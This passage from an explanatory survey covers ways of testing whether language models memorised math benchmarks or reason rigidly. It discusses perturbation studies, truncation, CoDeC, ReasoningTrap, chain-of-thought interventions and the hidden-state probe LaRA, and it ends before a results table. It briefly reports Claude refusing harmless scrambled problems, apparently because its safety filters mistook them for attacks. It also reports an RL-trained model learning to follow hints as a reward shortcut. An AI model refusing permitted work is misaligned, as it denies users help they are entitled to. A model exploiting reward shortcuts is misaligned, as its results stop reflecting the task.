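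Some models show almost no drop. In *GeoLaux*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems from Chinese school exams, and people checked the results. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 with extended thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B changed by −4.3 to +2.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the length of the solution. These models gave the original answer to the changed problem at most 1.3% of the time, or on about two of the 159 problems.

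Fu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of genuine reasoning and of a dataset free from leaks. It is good evidence against recalled answers, but it does not rule out a recalled method. In their example, the change doubles one length, which scales the whole figure by two. The answer changes from 3 + √2 to 6 + 2√2, and every step of the old solution still works with the new numbers.

### Making the old method fail

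A changed problem tests for a recalled method only if that method no longer solves it. For *MATH-Perturb*, 12 doctoral students edited problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH. For each problem, they wrote a simple version that the original method still solves and a hard version that needs a different, more difficult method. They kept the edits as small as possible and made sure both versions had new answers, each of which a second student checked.

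The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the figures are percentages of the 279 problems:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

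The hard versions would be harder even for a model that had never seen the originals, so the drop on them does not measure memorisation. To separate the two causes, the researchers looked at problems where a model failed the hard version but solved the original or the simple one. These made up 20% to 47% of all problems, depending on the model. They compared the wrong solutions with solutions to the easier versions. Some errors were slips in arithmetic, missed cases or gaps in knowledge. In others, the model reused the old technique or assumed the original conditions still held.

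The researchers read 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. These estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of about 22–61% and 11–47% if each is based on 20 errors. The researchers also had to infer the cause of each error from the model's written answer, and a model might misread a condition for reasons unrelated to the original problem.

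One of o1-mini's errors is hard to explain except by memorisation. In the original problem, the task is to find all whole numbers n that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and requires only the smallest n, which is 10. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini gave both 10 and 13, as if it still had to find every solution. It answered correctly in the other 15, so it could do the mathematics, and the familiar question interfered with its answer only some of the time.

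For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of errors on the hard versions repeated the answer to the original problem. The exceptions were o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, all among the strongest models tested. Stronger models make fewer ordinary mistakes, so repeated answers can make up a larger share of their errors.

The researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected many answers but made many others wrong, so most models gained less than 5%. A familiar solution can therefore mislead a model even when it is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to remember it from training.

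### Changing only the presentation

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that a model that fails after a problem's numbers are changed may have made an arithmetic mistake rather than a logical one. Changing only the presentation avoids this problem because the mathematics stays the same. Their benchmark applies 13 reversible changes to the text of AIME 2024 and 2025 problems. Some reverse the word order or mix two problems together, and others write the text in a zigzag across a grid. Where a change needs decoding, the prompt explains how to undo it.

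The average drops in accuracy were very uneven:

| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's drop came from refusals rather than wrong answers. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. Judged by accuracy alone, Claude would have looked similar to a 7-billion-parameter model with a quite different problem.

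They conclude that the reasoning of open models is overfit to standard text. But much of the drop is at least as likely to come from difficulty decoding the altered text. All the models did fairly well when words were replaced, and the open ones did worst when the change broke words into separate characters. Language models process text as tokens, so a task that depends on single characters is hard for them regardless of what they have memorised. On AIME 2024, Qwen3 scored 16% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns. Gemini's score fell from 99% to 65% with the same change.

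Researchers could measure how much of the drop in score comes from decoding by asking the model to write out the decoded problem before solving it, and scoring the two steps separately. A high score on the encoded problem would not rule out memorisation, because a model that decodes the text correctly can then recall the solution to the original problem.

Much milder changes also affect some models. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found that replacing the names in a problem, or writing "$5" as "5 dollars", changed the answers of three open models on 28.8% to 45.1% of problems. Changing number formats had a larger effect than changing names. If such small edits can change so many answers, a failure after rewording is weak evidence that the model memorised the original.

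### Comparing the drop on seen and unseen problems

A drop is much better evidence of memorisation when it appears on problems the model trained on and not on similar ones. MATH has separate training and test problems, and *MATH-Perturb* uses 164 of the first and 115 of the second. Developers may freely use the training problems but are supposed to leave out the test problems. The figures show accuracy on the original problems and their simple versions:

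| Model | Training problems, original → simple | Test problems, original → simple |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 → 7.3 | 5.2 → 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 → 35.4 | 24.4 → 26.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 → 93.3 | 94.8 → 97.4 |

MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model, is the clearest case of memorisation. When the problems were changed in a way that kept the solution method the same, it lost 25 points on the training problems and none on the test problems. Llama shows a smaller version of this pattern, and o1-mini shows no sign of it.

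On the hard versions, by contrast, o1-mini's accuracy fell by 14.6 points on the training problems and 17.4 points on the test problems. If the model had memorised particular training problems, its accuracy should have fallen more on those, unless it had also trained on the test problems. Added difficulty or a habit of using familiar methods would lower accuracy on both sets.

The same comparison could test for effects of RLVR if an auditor measured the drop on members and non-members before and after training. If RLVR made the model memorise solutions, the drop should grow more for members than for non-members. A larger drop on both groups after training would point to a general loss of flexibility, which is closer to rigidity.

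If a model's accuracy does not drop when the problems are changed, this is evidence that it did not recall the answers. It is also evidence against a recalled method if that method fails on the changed problems. It is not evidence that the benchmark was absent from the training data. A model can train on a problem many times and still solve its variants, because it learned the method or could already solve problems of that kind.

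### Giving the model only part of the question

Removing part of the problem avoids the question of difficulty, because skill cannot recover a number that the prompt does not contain. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 this way, cutting each problem at 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and letting the model continue by greedy decoding. They measured the share of problems where the model restored the missing text exactly and the share where the continuation contained the right answer.

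The table gives the percentage of problems restored exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% / 60% / 40% | Llama 3.1-8B, given 80% / 60% / 40% |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 / 54.6 / 39.2 | 17.8 / 3.8 / 0.6 |
| AMC | 55.4 / 42.2 / 36.1 | 4.8 / 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 / 20.0 / 16.7 | 13.3 / 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 / 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 / 0 / 0 | 5.0 / 0 / 0 |

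The 80% cut is too generous. AIME 2025 came out after the Qwen model, yet Qwen restored 5 of its 30 problems and Llama restored 3, presumably because contest questions often end in predictable ways. At 60%, neither model restored any AIME 2025 problems, while Qwen still restored 6 of the 30 from AIME 2024. Comparing the two years is the best control in the experiment because the problems come from the same contest.

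Given only 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen also reached the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. A model can sometimes reach the right answer by luck, as Wu and colleagues found Llama had on one AIME 2025 problem.

This is strong evidence of exposure, and a correct answer to an incomplete question suggests that the model also stored something about the solution. A poor score is much weaker evidence that the model has not seen the problem, because a model may have trained on a problem without being able to recite it. The test is probably least useful for problems that appeared only in RLVR, which does not directly train the model to reproduce the question.

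### Why random rewards can raise a benchmark score

Truncated questions helped to explain why RLVR improved Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. The same training did little for Llama or made it worse. Wu and colleagues considered whether Qwen had memorised the benchmark or was so good at mathematics that even poor training helped.

Qwen's base model had not been trained on the chat format used in the experiments, and it scored much lower with that format than with plain text. Much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its plain-text score.

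To test the two explanations, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 more, using expressions of five steps in one run and ten in another. Exact answers are rare on such problems, so the correct reward gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, it was

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right).$$

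If the true answer is 10 and the model gives 10.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.78. The model improved steadily when trained with this reward. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and performance collapsed with reversed rewards.

Random rewards should have no average effect, because they push each token up as often as down. Wu and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance:

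1. A token starts at probability 0.85. With the usual limits, clipping acts when the probability falls below 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 or rises above 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02.
2. Below 0.68, clipping blocks further pushes down but allows pushes up, so the net effect is upward.
3. Above 1.02 the net effect would be downward, but no probability can exceed 1.
4. The only net effect left is upward, so likely tokens tend to stay likely or become more so.

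A token that starts at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no such bias. Qwen gave high probabilities to its correct answers on MATH-500, so random rewards could strengthen them. On the ten-step arithmetic, typical probabilities were nearer 0.5. The model's responses before and after random-reward training also overlapped much more on MATH-500 (a score of 0.60 out of 1) than on the arithmetic (0.25).

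The mechanism is plausible, but it does not require memorisation, because a model can also give high probabilities to answers it works out reliably. Long arithmetic differs from contest mathematics in more than novelty, so a similar experiment on newly written contest problems would be a better test. The evidence that Qwen had memorised MATH-500 therefore comes mainly from the truncated questions.

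### Adding other problems from the same benchmark

Another probe changes the text before the problem rather than the problem itself. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method as CoDeC (contamination detection via context). An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model predict another example from that dataset, because it shows the style and format. If the model trained on the dataset, the example adds little and can disturb what the model has memorised.

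1. Take a text x from the dataset and compute the model's average log-probability per token.
2. Put one or more other texts from the same dataset in front of x and compute the average for x again.
3. Subtract the first value from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat for all N texts. The score is the share for which Δ is negative:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0].$$

A text counts if it becomes less likely, which makes Δ negative. A text that goes from −2.0 to −1.8 has a Δ of +0.2 and does not count, while one that goes from −0.5 to −0.6 has a Δ of −0.1 and does. If 85 of 100 texts in a dataset become less likely, the dataset scores 85%. Recall also puts other text before the candidate, but it uses text the model has not seen and scores each candidate separately.

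Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.76 for loss and 0.79 for Min-K%. This AUC is for ranking whole datasets, so it can't be compared with the AUCs for single problems in earlier sections. The unseen datasets included recent benchmarks and news, which differ from the training data in other ways, and those differences could also have helped separate them. In a second experiment that addresses this objection, the researchers fine-tuned models on a dataset, and its CoDeC score rose above 90% every time.

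Scores above 80% are treated as a warning. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, either because they resembled the training data or because their texts were so varied that one text gave no help with the next. Comparing several models on the same dataset helps identify such cases. In a survey of more than 40 recent models, most scored well below the warning level on common benchmarks, and the largest models generally scored very low.

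A high CoDeC score indicates that a model is familiar with a kind of text, but does not prove that the benchmark itself was in the training data. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a model also had a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. Familiarity can also come from rewritten or closely related questions.

A low score is also weak evidence about RLVR, because the controlled experiments trained models on the benchmark text itself.

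## Testing whether a model follows the problem or a familiar pattern

A model can follow a familiar pattern on a problem it has never seen. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Jang and colleagues altered the puzzle and stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. A reasoning model dismissed the statement as a typo and went through the usual Tower of Hanoi reasoning.

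A model can also get such a puzzle wrong because it misread the new condition or lacked the skill to solve it, so a test for rigidity has to rule out both explanations.

### How Jang and colleagues built their test set

The test set, ReasoningTrap, has 164 problems. Eighty are versions of ten classic puzzles, altered so that the answer is trivial. In one, the model is told that one of 12 coins is rumoured to be heavier, but also that all the coins are identical. It must then answer which coin is heavier, and the correct answer is none of them.

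The other 84 are altered mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote five new versions of each of 90 AIME problems and 130 hard MATH-500 problems, 1,100 in all. For example, one AIME problem was about the chance of winning exactly five of six races. In the new version, there is only one race and the runner is said to win it, so the answer is 1. A stronger OpenAI model, o4-mini, solved each version and checked that it was consistent, solvable and different from the original. After a person with mathematical expertise reviewed the versions that passed, 34 AIME and 50 MATH-500 versions remained.

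These checks missed some errors. Jang and colleagues print six of the mathematics problems as samples, and three have faulty reference answers:

- One requires all real x other than 1 for which (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The reference answer is 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is right.
- Another assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to the letters a to i, with a to f consecutive, and requires the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The reference answer is 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) = 6/504 = 1/84, which is smaller.
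- The third requires the least value of a + b, where b can be any number above 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

A model that answered these correctly would lose marks. Six samples are too few to estimate the error rate over all 84 problems, but the puzzle results are probably more reliable than the mathematics results.

### Counting only the attempts that understood the condition

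To separate rigidity from misreading, Jang and colleagues score only the attempts in which the model took in the altered condition. GPT-4o-mini reads the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judges whether any of the reasoning resembles a step of the reference solution. If it does, the attempt gets $p_k = 1$, and otherwise $p_k = 0$. The adjusted score is

$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\sum_k \mathbf{1}[\hat a_k = a_k^*]\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k},$$

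where $\hat a_k$ is the model's answer and $a_k^*$ the reference answer. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, passes the judge's check in 12 of them, and gets 6 of those 12 right. Its adjusted score is 6/12 = 50%. If the other four attempts are wrong, its plain accuracy is 6/16 = 37.5%.

The adjustment may favour ordinary models. Their answers are short, so 15 paragraphs can contain the whole solution. The judge may then reject an attempt because the solution is wrong, which removes a failure from the score. For a reasoning model, 15 paragraphs cover only the start of the working, so later failures still count. Plain accuracy doesn't have this bias, so it is a useful second measure.

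### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Jang and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. In some pairs, both are the same model with its long reasoning switched off or on. Each cell gives the ordinary model's percentage and then the reasoning model's:

| Pair | Puzzles, adjusted | Puzzles, plain accuracy | Altered AIME, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
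| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 40.9 → 39.1 | 30.2 → 38.4 | 59.1 → 49.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 74.3 → 38.3 | 67.7 → 37.2 | 45.1 → 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, off and on | 74.2 → 38.5 | 64.5 → 38.0 | 46.2 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66.2 → 51.7 | 54.0 → 50.6 | 54.7 → 49.1 |
| ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini | 63.6 → 56.4 | 58.6 → 29.5 | 38.3 → 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off and on | 70.1 → 69.4 | 65.9 → 65.6 | 58.6 → 50.5 |
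| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off and on | 80.0 → 65.9 | 73.3 → 52.8 | 57.8 → 57.0 |

The reasoning model has the lower adjusted score in every cell, but some of the differences are tiny. The reported margins of error are about 3 to 5 points on the puzzles and 5 to 8 on the altered AIME problems. QwQ-32B had higher plain accuracy on the puzzles than its ordinary counterpart because it passed the judge's check in 98% of attempts, compared with the counterpart's 73%.

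The clearest results come from the two Qwen3 models, which lost about 36 points on the puzzles when they reasoned at length. When Jang and colleagues made Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens, its adjusted score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33.3% to 53.7%. On the original AIME problems it fell from 75.4% to 31.1%, so shortening the reasoning does not help in general. Longer reasoning can also improve scores on altered problems. On the altered MATH-500 problems, o4-mini scored 39.1% at its lowest reasoning effort and 53.5% at its highest.

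### How much of the reasoning follows the old solution

Jang and colleagues also measure how far a model's working drifts towards the original problem. They call this the contamination ratio, but it does not measure whether test problems were in the training data.

1. Split the model's reasoning into paragraphs.
2. Compute an embedding of each paragraph, of the solution to the original problem and of the solution to the altered one.
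3. For each paragraph, compute its cosine similarity to both solutions.
4. The ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

$$S_{\text{contam}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}\big[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\big].$$

If 9 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 45%.

Accuracy hardly changed while the ratio stayed below about 40%, but dropped sharply above that. A model's working can apparently include some of the familiar solution and still return to the problem as given. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the ratio tended to grow as the working went on.

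The 40% figure depends on the embedding model and on how similar the two solutions are, so it may not apply to other test sets. A paragraph in which the model mentions the old method only to reject it can also count towards the ratio. The ratio is correlated with failure, but a high ratio may be a result of the failure as much as its cause, because a model that has already settled on the wrong answer will go on writing paragraphs that resemble the old solution.

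The ratio requires reference solutions to both versions of a problem, which a user with a new question won't have. Jang and colleagues propose watching for three patterns in the text instead. The model may reinterpret a plain condition in several ways, as when "permanently infertile" rabbits became temporarily infertile. It may blame a typo or a translation error, as with the Tower of Hanoi. Or it may attend to only part of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent part. They present this as a way to detect rigid reasoning early, but give no detection accuracy or false alarm rate. A model that finds a real typo would also show the second pattern.

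They did not measure token-level entropy on the altered problems either, so their results don't show whether a model is confident or hesitant when it overrides a condition. A natural place to measure it would be where the model restates the condition.

### Familiar wording or missing skill

A model that fails an altered puzzle might be unable to solve even the easy version. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by writing the same easy problem in unfamiliar words. One of their 97 puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

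The chameleons can't all become the same colour, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. For all of them to match, two counts must reach zero together, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The differences in the original puzzle are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is divisible by 3. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

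Malek and colleagues then reworded 64 of the puzzles, replacing the chameleons with football fans who switch teams but keeping the easy logic. Every model did better on the reworded versions than on those that resembled the famous puzzle. The models therefore had at least some of the skill they needed, and the familiar wording hurt their performance.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a similar effect with questions that resemble the birthday paradox, a well-known problem about shared birthdays, but can be answered by counting the rooms. The text mentions "a room", so the answer is 1. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant details, which made the resemblance to the paradox harder to recognise.

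This failure does not require long reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models without extended reasoning, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the story makes sense without a trick. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly compared with 50.5% of the real ones.

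Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and measured how well they completed the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. Memorising one problem can therefore make a model rigid on another it has never seen. A membership test on the altered riddle would correctly show no exposure but would not reveal why the model failed.

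### Changing a step in the reasoning

Another kind of probe alters the model's working rather than the problem. Suppose the model must find a two-digit number N, given that putting a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times N. Then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N = 64. A tester stops the model early in its working, inserts a false statement about multiplying by 9, and lets the model continue. The model may point out the error and correct it, follow it to a wrong answer, or reach 64 without mentioning it.

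Earlier work gave little reason to expect models to repair errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) summarises studies from 2024 in which ordinary models struggled to find an error, though they could fix it once they knew where it was. The models also often changed right answers to wrong ones when reviewing their own work.

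Reasoning models do much better. Von Recum and colleagues took 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their models could solve and altered each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They used seven kinds of change, including a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters and a passage from Wikipedia. The models then continued each altered text eight times. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well.

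Paraphrasing the reasoning so far lowered accuracy most consistently, even though the paraphrase contained no errors. It removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in normal reasoning expressed doubt, compared with about 8% after the paraphrase, and the models often stopped sooner. A drop in accuracy after the reasoning is altered can therefore come from a change in style rather than from a false step.

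Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found recovery much less reliable. They inserted part of the model's own reasoning about a different question, typically a fifth of the full text. On mathematics problems that all 15 of their models had solved in every attempt, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. The small Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time, while AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best benchmark scores, recovered 33.4% of the time. These insertions were longer than most of von Recum and colleagues' and matched the model's style, which probably made them harder to notice.

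Insertions did the most harm at the beginning, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the model's original first paragraph, recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two of the models. Many failures may therefore come from losing track of the question rather than from being unable to abandon a line of reasoning.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often give the right final answer even though an inserted error has corrupted the written reasoning. The model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down, or it may have memorised the answer. Repeating the test on newly written problems would help distinguish these explanations.

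Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete sentences instead of inserting errors. They call a model rigid if its answer stays the same whichever sentence they delete. On GSM8K, deleting one sentence changed o4-mini's answer 87.5% of the time and GPT-5.4's 8.8%. Jang and colleagues measure a different property. A model can depend on every sentence of a familiar solution that doesn't fit the problem, and a model's answer may stay the same because it understands the problem well enough to fill in the missing step.

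None of these insertions directly tests whether a model is drawn to a familiar solution. A more direct test would be to alter a puzzle, insert the first step of the original solution, and measure how often the model returns to the altered condition.

### Does reinforcement learning cause the rigidity?

Researchers have not yet shown that reinforcement learning causes the gaps between paired models. Most of the model pairs that Jang and colleagues compare differ in more than reinforcement learning, and each Qwen3 pair is one set of weights run in two modes, so its training is identical. The large Qwen3 gaps show an effect of reasoning at length. The training that taught the model to reason this way may be responsible, but it included more than reinforcement learning.

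Jang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five models that other groups had built on Qwen2.5-7B using different reinforcement learning methods. On the altered AIME problems, the instruction-tuned model had an adjusted score of 63.0%, and the other five scored between 47.5% and 59.2%. But on the altered MATH-500 problems, one of the five scored slightly higher than the instruction-tuned model. Another of the five, Satori-7B, has a score on the altered AIME problems that is based on fewer than 6% of its attempts, because the judge rejected the rest.

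The other models may also not all have started from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, so the comparison can mix the effects of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. A heading on the project's web page states that reinforcement learning objectives worsen rigidity, but the paper concludes only that they may, and acknowledges that it does not identify which part of the training is responsible.

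Better-controlled experiments exist for changes to the reasoning, but their results are mixed. Li and Goyal fine-tuned two small models on AM-Thinking-32B's correct solutions until further SFT brought little improvement. Like their teacher, the small models recovered poorly from distractions. RLVR with GRPO then improved their recovery by 15.3% to 28.9%, and they did better than versions given more SFT instead. One possible reason is that RLVR, unlike SFT on correct solutions, lets a model practise on its own mistakes.

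Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, found that reinforcement learning made another measure worse. They inserted plausible but wrong reasoning and checked two things: whether the model explained any change of position, and whether the insertion affected its conclusion. An answer had to pass both checks to count as faithful. The percentages below are for two model families, each with roughly the same architecture and pre-training throughout:

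| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| SFT | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without SFT | 58.7 | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the score by 10 to 14 points, but without SFT it made almost no difference. The score is a poor measure of rigidity because a model that points out the inserted error and returns to its original conclusion fails Han and colleagues' second check, which requires the insertion to affect the conclusion. Some of the decline could therefore come from models correcting the inserted error more often. Across the 12 models in their main test, though, unexplained changes of position were the more common failure.

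Basu and Chakraborty reach the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning, because answers from o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 depended heavily on individual steps. But they compared finished models from different developers. Their argument is also circular for Grok-4, because they classified its reasoning mode as lacking this training partly from how it behaved in their test.

A model's behaviour probably also depends on which shortcuts the reward allows. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems that came with hints. Its accuracy levelled off near 75%, about what it would get by following the hints. During training, its answers came to depend more on the hint in the prompt and less on the written reasoning. Reinforcement learning can thus teach a shortcut when the shortcut earns the reward, although following a hint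 differs from falling back on a familiar solution.

Other evidence suggests causes unrelated to reinforcement learning. *When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models and found that step-by-step reasoning made them worse at following instructions, even when prompting alone produced the reasoning. Reasoning sometimes led the models to neglect simple constraints or add unnecessary content.

A direct test would give the same altered problems to a model immediately before and after RLVR, and to a copy that received a similar amount of further SFT. Reworded versions, like those with the football fans, would show whether any new failures came from familiar wording or from a loss of skill. Using the same limit on reasoning length throughout would help separate the effect of the training from that of longer answers.

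## Altering the question and measuring the hidden states

An auditor who has a model's weights can examine its hidden states as well as its answers. Each layer of a language model computes a hidden state (a list of numbers) for every token and passes it to the next layer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers. Only the last layer's states are converted into probabilities for the next token, so earlier layers could contain traces of training that the output does not show.

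RLVR also makes the output probabilities less informative. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024. The model's average confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their measure of over-confidence, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy wherever confidence is higher, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A detector can still work when calibration is poor, but the differences in confidence it uses to rank answers become very small when nearly every answer has a confidence close to 1.

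Membership is not always detectable from hidden states either. Dai and colleagues found that RLVR changed hidden states substantially, but almost equally for members and non-members. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the last token's hidden state to detect SFT contamination, and its AUC fell from 0.66 to about 0.51 after GRPO.

Both of these studies used unaltered text. In May 2026, Gwak and colleagues introduced LaRA (layer-wise representation analysis), which alters the question and measures how the hidden states change.

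### How LaRA measures the response

1. GPT-4o-mini writes K similar questions, which keep the structure of the original but use different numbers.
2. In the original and in each similar question, a blank replaces one key piece of information, such as a starting distance.
3. GPT-4o-mini paraphrases each blanked question M times and leaves the blank in place.
4. The model under test reads all these texts. At each layer, LaRA averages the hidden states over the tokens of a text, which gives one list of numbers, h, per text and layer.

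Let $q_0$ be the original question, $q_1$ to $q_K$ the similar ones, and $q_i^-$ the blanked version of $q_i$. Blanking shifts the hidden state by $\Delta_i = h(q_i) - h(q_i^-)$. The first measure compares the size of the original's shift with the sizes for the similar questions:

$$\text{RSM} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert - \mu_S}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\lVert \Delta_1 \rVert$ to $\lVert \Delta_K \rVert$. The second measure is the cosine similarity between the original's shift and the average shift of the similar questions:

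$$\text{DC} = \cos\Big(\Delta_0,\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i\Big).$$

The third uses the paraphrases. For each question, $R_i$ is the average distance of its M paraphrases from their own mean, and

$$\text{RSI} = \frac{R_0 - \mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ again come from the similar questions. The abbreviations stand for representation shift magnitude, directional collapse and representation stability index. The last name is misleading, because a higher RSI means that the paraphrases are more spread out and the representation is less stable.

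Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Blanking the original question shifts it by (3, 4), which has length 5. Blanking three similar questions gives shifts of (0, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 4), with lengths 2, 3 and 4. These lengths have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so RSM is (5 − 3)/1 = 2. The average of the three shifts is (1, 2), and DC is its cosine similarity with (3, 4), which is 11/(5 × 2.24) = 0.98. If blanking the original question had shifted the hidden state by (4, −3) instead, RSM would still be 2, but DC would be −0.18.

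For the third measure, suppose the hidden states of the original question's paraphrases lie 0.5 from their mean on average, while the same distance for similar questions averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. RSI is then −2.5, so rewording the original moves its hidden state much less than rewording a similar question usually does.

Comparing a question with similar ones should remove the effects of its subject and structure if the similar questions are sound, but at least one of the printed examples is not. In the original geometry problem, points A and B start 1 apart, and after two rotations the distance from A to the new position of B is 4/3. GPT-4o-mini changed these distances to 2 and 5/4, but no angle can make the second distance smaller than the first. An impossible problem is a questionable basis for comparison, although the error may do little harm because the model under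 test does not have to solve the problem.

### From three measures to one score

The three measures have different scales, and their typical values vary between layers. LaRA therefore compares each value with those of clean examples (known non-members). It first compresses extreme values with a logarithm, then subtracts the clean median and divides by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the median distance of clean values from the clean median). The factor 1.4826 makes this deviation comparable to a standard deviation when the values are normally distributed.

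Suppose five clean examples have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Their median is 0.5 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1, so a suspect value of 0.8 becomes 0.3/0.148 = 2.0. If the largest clean value were 9 instead of 0.9, the result would be the same, but the ordinary standard deviation would rise to 3.8 and, measured against it, the suspect value would no longer stand out.

LaRA then sums these deviations across the layers and combines the three measures. A higher total counts as stronger evidence of exposure. One member it missed had component scores of 0.15, 0.42 and 0.31 and a final score of 0.295, which is their average. An AIME 2026 problem it wrongly flagged had components of 1.19, 9.77 and 0.37. The second component, which measures direction, was large enough to cause the flag by itself.

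### Results on released models and logic puzzles

Gwak and colleagues tested three released models trained with reinforcement learning. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME and LIMR both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the third model belongs to the separate Olmo family. For each, they compared 30 contest-style problems from the training data with 30 from AIME 2026. The intervals below come from Hanley and McNeil's formula:

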